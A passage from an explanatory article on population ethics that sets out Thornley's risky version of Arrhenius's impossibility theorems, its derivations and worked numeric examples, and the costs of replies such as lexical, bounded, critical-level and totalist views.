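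He also offers a simpler comparison, in reply to a reader who doubted that anyone with lexical preferences would accept the conditions. Suppose one apple is better than any number of oranges, and oranges are better than bananas. The first option is an apple and a large number of bananas for certain. The second is the same number of oranges for certain, plus one more fruit, which is almost certainly an apple but has a tiny chance of being an orange. Thornley thinks the second option seems better if the number is large enough and the chance small enough. If so, we can rank one apple above any number of oranges and still accept a tiny risk of losing the apple in return for many oranges.

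The example supports a single trade in which the person starts with the apple for certain. The risky conditions also cover someone whose chance of getting the apple has already fallen to p and who loses that remaining chance in the next trade. Critics of the theorem focus on the requirement that the conditions apply uniformly across such cases.

### From a small risk to a certain loss

Together with transitivity, each risky condition implies the corresponding exact condition over W*. To derive Non-Elitism, choose levels a and c and let m and p = 1/r be the values that Risky Non-Elitism supplies. Let n = rm. Start with one person at a, n people at c and any permitted background X, and divide the n people into r groups of m. Each step adds p to the first person's risk and raises one group from c to a−1:

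X + ⟦a⟧ + rm⟦c⟧

≼ X + [(1−p)⟦a⟧, p⟦a−1⟧] + m⟦a−1⟧ + (r−1)m⟦c⟧

≼ X + [(1−2p)⟦a⟧, 2p⟦a−1⟧] + 2m⟦a−1⟧ + (r−2)m⟦c⟧

≼ …

≼ X + ⟦a−1⟧ + rm⟦a−1⟧

At each step, the groups that are not rising count as part of the background. They are all at c or a−1, so the background stays within the permitted range. It changes at each step, so m and p must not depend on it. After r steps the risk is rp = 1, so the first person is certain to be at a−1, and all n others have gained. By transitivity, the last line is at least as good as the first, which is what Non-Elitism requires.

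The derivation of General Non-Extreme Priority has the same form. One person's risk of falling from a+1 to a rises by p at each step, while another m people rise from a barely positive level to a very positive one. Again, n = rm is enough. The value of n can be huge (10¹⁰³ if p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and m is 1,000), but the exact conditions require only that it be finite.

### Transitivity

The risky conditions compare each prospect only with the next one in the series, so Thornley needs transitivity to compare the first with the last. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" is not transitive. Their best-known examples are series of this kind, in which every step seems an improvement but the last item seems worse than the first. Someone persuaded by them could accept all the conditions and avoid the contradiction.

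John Broome regards transitivity as a matter of logic because he thinks it is part of the meaning of "better than". Arrhenius is inclined to agree. Thornley says that to deny transitivity is at worst to deny a logical truth, and at best to change radically our understanding of value and rational choice. Temkin himself has suggested that without transitivity there might be no rational basis for choosing between almost any alternatives. Arrhenius replies that this would need to be shown, and argues elsewhere that it is false.

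Thornley himself objects that giving up transitivity may not help. He has restated his theorems as claims about what people ought to choose, without assuming that any relation is transitive. The result is a moral dilemma, in which every available action is wrong. Someone who denies transitivity to avoid the contradiction would still have to explain why the conditions about choice are mistaken.

This objection applies less directly to Thornley's theorem. Restating it in the same way would require risky conditions about choice, and presumably a situation in which every prospect in the series is available at once. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a single derivation of Non-Elitism involves more than 10¹⁰⁰ prospects. Even so, if a dilemma is possible in principle, it is still a problem for the conditions, and most philosophers would rather give up one of them than transitivity.

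### The Risky First Theorem with numbers

The First Theorem shows most simply how the pieces fit together. Over W*, its Quantity condition is doubtful wherever there is a gap. Thornley replaces it with *Risky Quantity*, the condition that adding enough people at a lower positive level makes up for a fixed increase in the risk that the better-off people fall to that level. The exact form is:

For any level a in W* with a > 1 and any number m, there are a number h and a probability p = 1/r, where r is a whole number, such that, for any k from 0 to 1 − p and any whole number g ≥ 0,

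[(1−k)m⟦a⟧, (k)m⟦a−1⟧] + g⟦a−1⟧ ≼ [(1−k−p)m⟦a⟧, (k+p)m⟦a−1⟧] + (g+h)⟦a−1⟧

The m people share the same risk, so they are either all at a or all at a−1. Here g is the number of people that earlier steps added.

Let β be 4, and suppose that there is a gap between levels 3 and 4 and that Risky Quantity holds with p = 1/4 and h = 10. We start with one person at level 4. Each row in the table below describes a prospect that is at least as good as the one above it.

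| Chance that the first person is at 4 | Chance that the first person is at 3 | Other people at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 20 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 |

So 41 lives at level 3 are at least as good as one life at level 4. This does not yet contradict Quality, which permits the two to be equally good, so the proof moves down one more level. The same reasoning shows that some number of lives at level 2, say 100, is at least as good as the 41 lives at level 3. Egalitarian Dominance implies that 100 lives at level 3 are better than 100 at level 2. By transitivity, 100 lives at level 3 are better than the one life at level 4.

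Now suppose that one life at level 4 is enough to satisfy Quality, meaning it is at least as good as any number of lives at level 3. Then 100 lives at level 3 are not better than that one life, which is a contradiction. If a million lives at level 4 were needed to satisfy Quality, the proof would begin with a million. Smaller values of p or larger values of h would make the series longer or the populations bigger, but would not remove the contradiction.

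### The Risky Sixth Theorem and the others

Since the risky conditions and transitivity imply Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority over W*, the rest of Arrhenius's proof of the Sixth Theorem applies unchanged. The result is the *Risky Sixth Theorem*: no ranking of population prospects satisfies both of these risky conditions together with Weak Quality Addition, Weak Non-Sadism and Egalitarian Dominance.

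A lexical view that satisfies the other three conditions must therefore violate one of the two risky conditions or deny transitivity. If we rank prospects by their expected totals of higher and lower goods, Lexical Totalism violates Risky Non-Elitism. Adding 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to one person's risk of falling from (1, 0) to (0, 3) reduces the expected total of higher goods by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no gain in lower goods can make up for that, however many people receive it.

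Egalitarian Dominance, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition still compare populations that are certain to exist, and Thornley argues that real choices are never between such populations. A conflict involving these conditions probably still matters in practice, because a dominance principle extends it to risky prospects. Suppose that two prospects each carry a 1 percent chance of the same population Z, in the same circumstances, and otherwise bring about A and B respectively. We would naturally rank the prospects in the same order as A and B. If so, any contradiction in the ranking of A and B reappears in the ranking of the two prospects, both of which are non-trivial if Z differs from A and B.

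Thornley amends all six theorems in this way. The table lists the conditions that he replaces, and the others stay the same.

| Theorem | Original conditions | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| First | Quantity | Risky Quantity |
| Second | Inequality Aversion | Risky Non-Elitism |
| Third | Inequality Aversion; Non-Extreme Priority | Risky Non-Elitism; Risky Non-Extreme Priority |
| Fourth | Non-Elitism; General Non-Extreme Priority | Risky versions of both |
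| Fifth | General Non-Elitism; General Non-Extreme Priority | Risky versions of both |
| Sixth | Non-Elitism; General Non-Extreme Priority | Risky versions of both |

Non-Extreme Priority concerns only the case in which one person falls from welfare level 3 to −1 while others rise from 3 to β. General Non-Elitism is Non-Elitism without any limit on the welfare levels in the background population.

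The change to the Second and Third Theorems matters most to defenders of Lexical Totalism, who could previously dismiss Inequality Aversion as implausible. Thornley now derives that condition from Risky Non-Elitism via Non-Elitism over W*.

To apply the derivation to Haydn and the oyster, let a be Haydn's level, a−1 the level of an oyster that lives for 100 years, and c the level of one that lives for 99. Suppose Risky Non-Elitism holds with p = 1/4 and m = 10. After four steps, 41 oysters that live for 100 years are at least as good as one Haydn and 40 oysters that live for 99. Repeating this for ten Haydns shows that 410 of the longer-lived oysters are at least as good as the ten Haydns and 400 of the shorter-lived oysters. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, the number of shorter-lived oysters rises from 400 to 10¹⁰², but replacing every Haydn with an oyster still makes things no worse. Someone who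 finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject Risky Non-Elitism, even though each small increase in risk may seem harmless.

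## Replies to the theorem and what each one costs

Lexical Totalism violates Risky Non-Elitism at the gap between (1, 0) and (0, 3), so its defenders will most naturally reject that condition. They can keep the other four, including Risky General Non-Extreme Priority. Lexical Totalism satisfies this condition because two people rising to excellent lives add at least two units of higher goods, while one person's fall to the next level on W* removes at most one, whatever the probabilities are.

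### Rejecting Risky Non-Elitism

Thornley offered the comparison of apples, oranges and bananas in a May 2021 online discussion of the theorem, in reply to a reader named Ben West. West had assumed that someone who ranks one apple above any number of oranges would also rank any chance of an apple above any chance of an orange. The comparison makes Risky Non-Elitism attractive, but a lexical theorist of the kind West described can consistently reject the condition.

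This reply requires giving up continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory. If outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C, continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith doubts that the axiom is obvious, since many people think that no minor benefit could justify any risk of a severe harm.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every lexical view has trouble with such cases. Suppose that an artistic masterpiece is better than any amount of lesser goods. A donor can either help many people whose lives are barely worth living or fund an art school that might produce a masterpiece. How probable must the masterpiece be for the art school to be the better choice? Huemer considers three answers:

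- **Any probability above zero.** Then it seems that all charitable money should go to art, because paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece.
- **Only certainty.** Then the priority of masterpieces never affects a decision, because nobody is ever certain of producing one.
- **Some threshold in between.** Then two gifts can each be a mistake although the donor should make both. Suppose that two artists need $10,000 each, and that each gift has a chance just below the threshold of leading to a masterpiece. Each gift on its own should go to the poor instead, but together the two gifts exceed the threshold.

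Lexical Totalism with expected values gives the first answer. It also makes lower goods almost irrelevant in practice, because they matter only when two options have exactly the same expected total of higher goods.

Lee-Stronach (2017) argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that lexical views can still give satisfactory guidance. As Smith describes this defence, we may treat a risk below some threshold as if it were zero. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. If that chance is below the threshold, we can ignore it and make the drive, even if curing any number of headaches would not justify a certain death.

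This defence is consistent with Thornley's judgment about the apple, because someone who starts with the apple for certain can accept a tiny risk of losing it. But Risky Non-Elitism applies to every starting risk, and the defence satisfies it only for the first trades in the series. Once a further 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes the total risk over the threshold, we can no longer ignore the risk, and no gain in lower goods makes up for it.

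Ignoring small risks also makes decisions depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians but ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3 percent. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. The second commander's missile has a 0.2 percent chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2 percent chance of hitting one with 101. The first commander must not run the test, but the second may, although the two tests are about equally dangerous.

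The problem is worse for choices about populations, because their outcomes can differ in countless details. Smith shows that if we divide the outcomes finely enough, all of them fall below the probability threshold, leaving nothing from which to calculate an expected value. To avoid this, Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the most probable outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but finer divisions can still change the ranking.

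Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones, where an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need one, and describing the crash in more detail does not change that. But this doesn't seem to help with the risky conditions. If the added risk comes from picking a pill at random from a huge pile that contains one poisoned pill, picking that pill would need no special explanation, so we could not ignore the risk, however large the pile.

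Nebel makes the lexical reply less extreme by using incommensurability. This version keeps the threshold Δ for higher goods and adds a second number δ, the largest amount of lower goods that exactly Δ units of higher goods outweigh. A gain in higher goods of more than Δ outweighs any loss of lower goods. A smaller gain outweighs a loss only if the ratio of gain to loss is greater than Δ/δ, and otherwise the two options are incommensurable. We rank prospects by applying the same rule to their expected totals.

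Let Δ be 9 and δ be 900. A 1-in-100 risk of losing one unit of higher goods lowers the expected total of higher goods by 0.01. Taking the risk makes things worse if it brings less than one expected unit of lower goods; otherwise, the two prospects are incommensurable. Taking the risk is therefore never at least as good as avoiding it, so the view still violates Risky Non-Elitism. But Nebel counts an act as permissible if no alternative has greater expected value, so taking the risk can be permissible.

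On this view, Huemer's donor ought to support both artists but need not support either considered alone. Nebel does not find this absurd. If you promised two cookies to a friend's two children and have already eaten one, you may do no further wrong by eating the other.

The view is very permissive, since it always allows funding the art school, however unlikely a masterpiece is. Nebel replies that tiny probabilities cause problems for expected value theory anyway. But Nebel concedes that the view violates a principle of prudence about risks within a single life, and finds that principle very hard to reject.

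### The uniformity objection

Thomas gives a separate argument from risk against a lexical view of Parfit's. Let A be a world with many excellent lives, Z a world with even more lives that are barely worth living, and Z+ a world like Z with ten times as many lives. One prospect guarantees Z+, while another will almost certainly bring about Z but has a tiny chance of bringing about A. If that chance is small enough, it is hard to deny that the first prospect is better.

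Suppose that Z+ is better when the chance of A is 1 in 100. Then the difference in value between A and Z is less than a million times the difference between Z+ and Z. But if each additional life barely worth living adds as much value as the last, a large enough population of such lives exceeds Z by more than a million times the difference between Z+ and Z, so it is better than A. To avoid this conclusion, one must either let a tiny chance of A outweigh the near-certain loss or hold that additional lives add less and less value.

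Michael St Jules, in the discussion with Thornley, proposed a view that takes the second option. Let H and L be a population's total higher and lower goods, with H always a whole number. The population's value is

f(H, L) = H + arctan(L)/π

and we rank prospects by their expected value of f. The arctangent increases with L but always stays between −π/2 and π/2, so the second term stays between −1/2 and 1/2. No difference in lower goods can therefore outweigh a whole unit of higher goods. For populations that are certain to exist, the ranking is exactly that of Lexical Totalism.

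It differs under risk, because a small enough chance of losing a unit of higher goods now costs less than some gains in lower goods. How small the chance must be depends on how many lower goods there are already:

| Total lower goods at the start | Value of one more unit | Limit on the risk of losing one higher unit that lower goods can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | about 0.0000003 | about 0.0003 |
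| 1,000,000 | about 0.0000000000003 | about 0.0000003 |

Risky Non-Elitism requires a single pair of m and p to work for every background population. No such pair exists here, because for any p we can choose a background with so many lower goods that no further amount of them makes up for the added risk.

Thornley replied that St Jules's view violates both risky conditions because they require a single p that works for every starting risk k, whereas on that view p may have to depend on k. St Jules then noticed that the conditions also require the same p to work for every background population X. A calculation shows that this requirement, rather than the one about k, causes the violation.

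Suppose X is empty, one person risks falling from (1, 0) to (0, 3), and another rises from (0, 2) to (0, 3). The second person's gain is worth about 0.045 if the first person is at (1, 0) and about 0.010265 if the first person is at (0, 3). So the gain is worth more than 0.01 on average whatever k is, while a further risk of 1/100 lowers the value by less than 0.01. This means m = 1 and p = 1/100 work for every k. The same reasoning gives suitable numbers for any other fixed background. But if X contains a million people at (0, 2), a risk of 1/100 is far too high, no matter how many people gain.

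The view also satisfies Risky General Non-Extreme Priority in its exact form, contrary to Thornley's first reaction. As on Lexical Totalism, it is enough for two people to rise to excellent lives. One unit of higher goods remains after the other person's fall, and no change in L can cancel it. So if we weaken Risky Non-Elitism to let m and p vary with X, this view satisfies all five conditions, and they no longer contradict each other.

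St Jules concluded that the theorem relies heavily on uniformity. Informal statements of the conditions often leave it out, which he took as a sign that it is not so compelling. Thornley agreed. St Jules's remarks weaken the claim that the conditions are very hard to deny, since the examples that make Risky Non-Elitism attractive don't specify the size of the rest of the population.

Uniformity has an independent motivation in what Nebel calls separability, the principle that we should be able to compare outcomes without knowing about people whom the choice does not affect, such as the long dead or the inhabitants of distant planets. If separability holds for prospects, values of m and p that work with an empty background work with every background. St Jules's view violates separability. On that view, the 1-in-100 risk just described is worth taking if the two people are alone in the universe,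 but not if a million people at (0, 2) live on a planet that neither will ever hear of. Barrington argues more generally that, given modest further assumptions, separability is incompatible with any view on which some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones.

Bounding the value of lower goods has another drawback. On St Jules's formula, one life at (0, 1) for certain has a value of 0.25. An even chance of a trillion such lives, with nobody existing otherwise, has a value just below 0.25, so the formula ranks it as worse than the one certain life. Other bounded formulas give different numbers but the same kind of result.

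Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, also use ordinary expected utility theory to defend the idea that some considerations outweigh any number of lesser ones. One can do this by counting a first headache as 1 unit of harm, a second as 1/2, a third as 1/4 and so on, and a death as 2, so that no number of headaches adds up to a death. Smith objects that this places different values on the wellbeing of different people, since the same headache counts for less when more people already have one.

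### Vagueness

Thomas suggests that vagueness may lessen the force of impossibility theorems. Many of them resemble the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. If it is vague which in a series of small trades first makes things worse, each trade can seem acceptable even though they cannot all be acceptable.

This diagnosis fits a view on which we may ignore risks below some vague threshold. It does not fit Lexical Totalism, which violates Risky Non-Elitism at the gap for every starting risk, and on which it isn't vague where the trades become unacceptable. Thomas remains somewhat pessimistic, because the simple models that show how vagueness could work do not seem promising in themselves. Vagueness also doesn't seem to answer the argument about A and Z, which requires only rough comparisons of value.

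### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Thornley's own response is to accept Totalism. Ranking prospects by expected total welfare satisfies every condition except Weak Quality Addition. Thornley thinks we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and even the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because every alternative is worse.

The economist Dean Spears welcomed the result in the same discussion, but objected to the assumption that a "satisfactory" view must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Without that assumption, a satisfactory population ethics is possible. Thornley agreed, and explained that the article's title alludes to Arrhenius's. Also in 2021, twenty-nine scholars, including Spears, published a statement in the journal *Utilitas* arguing that a view is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

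Many who accept the Repugnant Conclusion think it seems repugnant only because we underestimate lives barely worth living. On their view, even the lives of affluent Westerners may be barely worth living. Nebel objects that this makes a mirror image of the conclusion harder to accept. Totalism also implies that, for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives just below neutral would be worse. If affluent Westerners are only just above neutral, enough lives only slightly worse than theirs could together be worse than billions of lives of constant torture.

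Risk makes Totalism's implications more extreme. Nebel reports a result from Arrhenius and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, the "risky very sadistic conclusion". Take any population of excellent lives, any population of horrible lives, and any probability below 1. Totalism with expected values implies that the excellent lives for certain are worse than a gamble that brings the horrible lives with that probability and otherwise brings lives barely worth living, if there are enough of the latter. For example, ten billion lives at welfare level 100 have a total of one trillion. A gamble with a 99 percent chance of ten billion lives at −100 and a 1 percent chance of 200 trillion lives at 1 is better, because its expected total is 1.01 trillion. Nebel finds this less plausible than what the threshold view implies about risk.

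Arrhenius and Stefánsson also prove impossibility theorems about risky prospects. They use a form of state-wise dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it turns out better however the uncertainty is resolved. This extends conflicts from cases where the population is certain to cases where it is uncertain. But as Thornley notes in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, it is less clear that these theorems hold without Finite Fine-Grainedness. State-wise dominance does not divide a large loss into small risks, so defenders of a lexical view may be able to answer these theorems in the same way as Arrhenius's original ones.

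Averagism and critical-level views can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without a lexical structure, but they violate Weak Non-Sadism. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before summing. If the amount is 5, each life at welfare 1 contributes −4, so adding enough such lives is worse than adding any given number of tormented ones.

The table shows which of the five conditions of the Risky Sixth Theorem each view violates, assuming that we rank prospects by the expected value of whatever the view measures and that the critical level is higher than the welfare of any life barely worth living.

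| View | Condition it violates | What one must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Weak Quality Addition | The Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| Averagism | Weak Non-Sadism | Adding tormented lives can be better than adding many lives worth living |
| Critical-level view | Weak Non-Sadism | The same |
| Lexical Totalism | Risky Non-Elitism | Any risk to a higher good outweighs every gain in lower goods |
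| Bounded lexical view (St Jules) | Risky Non-Elitism | Whether a risk is worth taking depends on people whom it does not affect |
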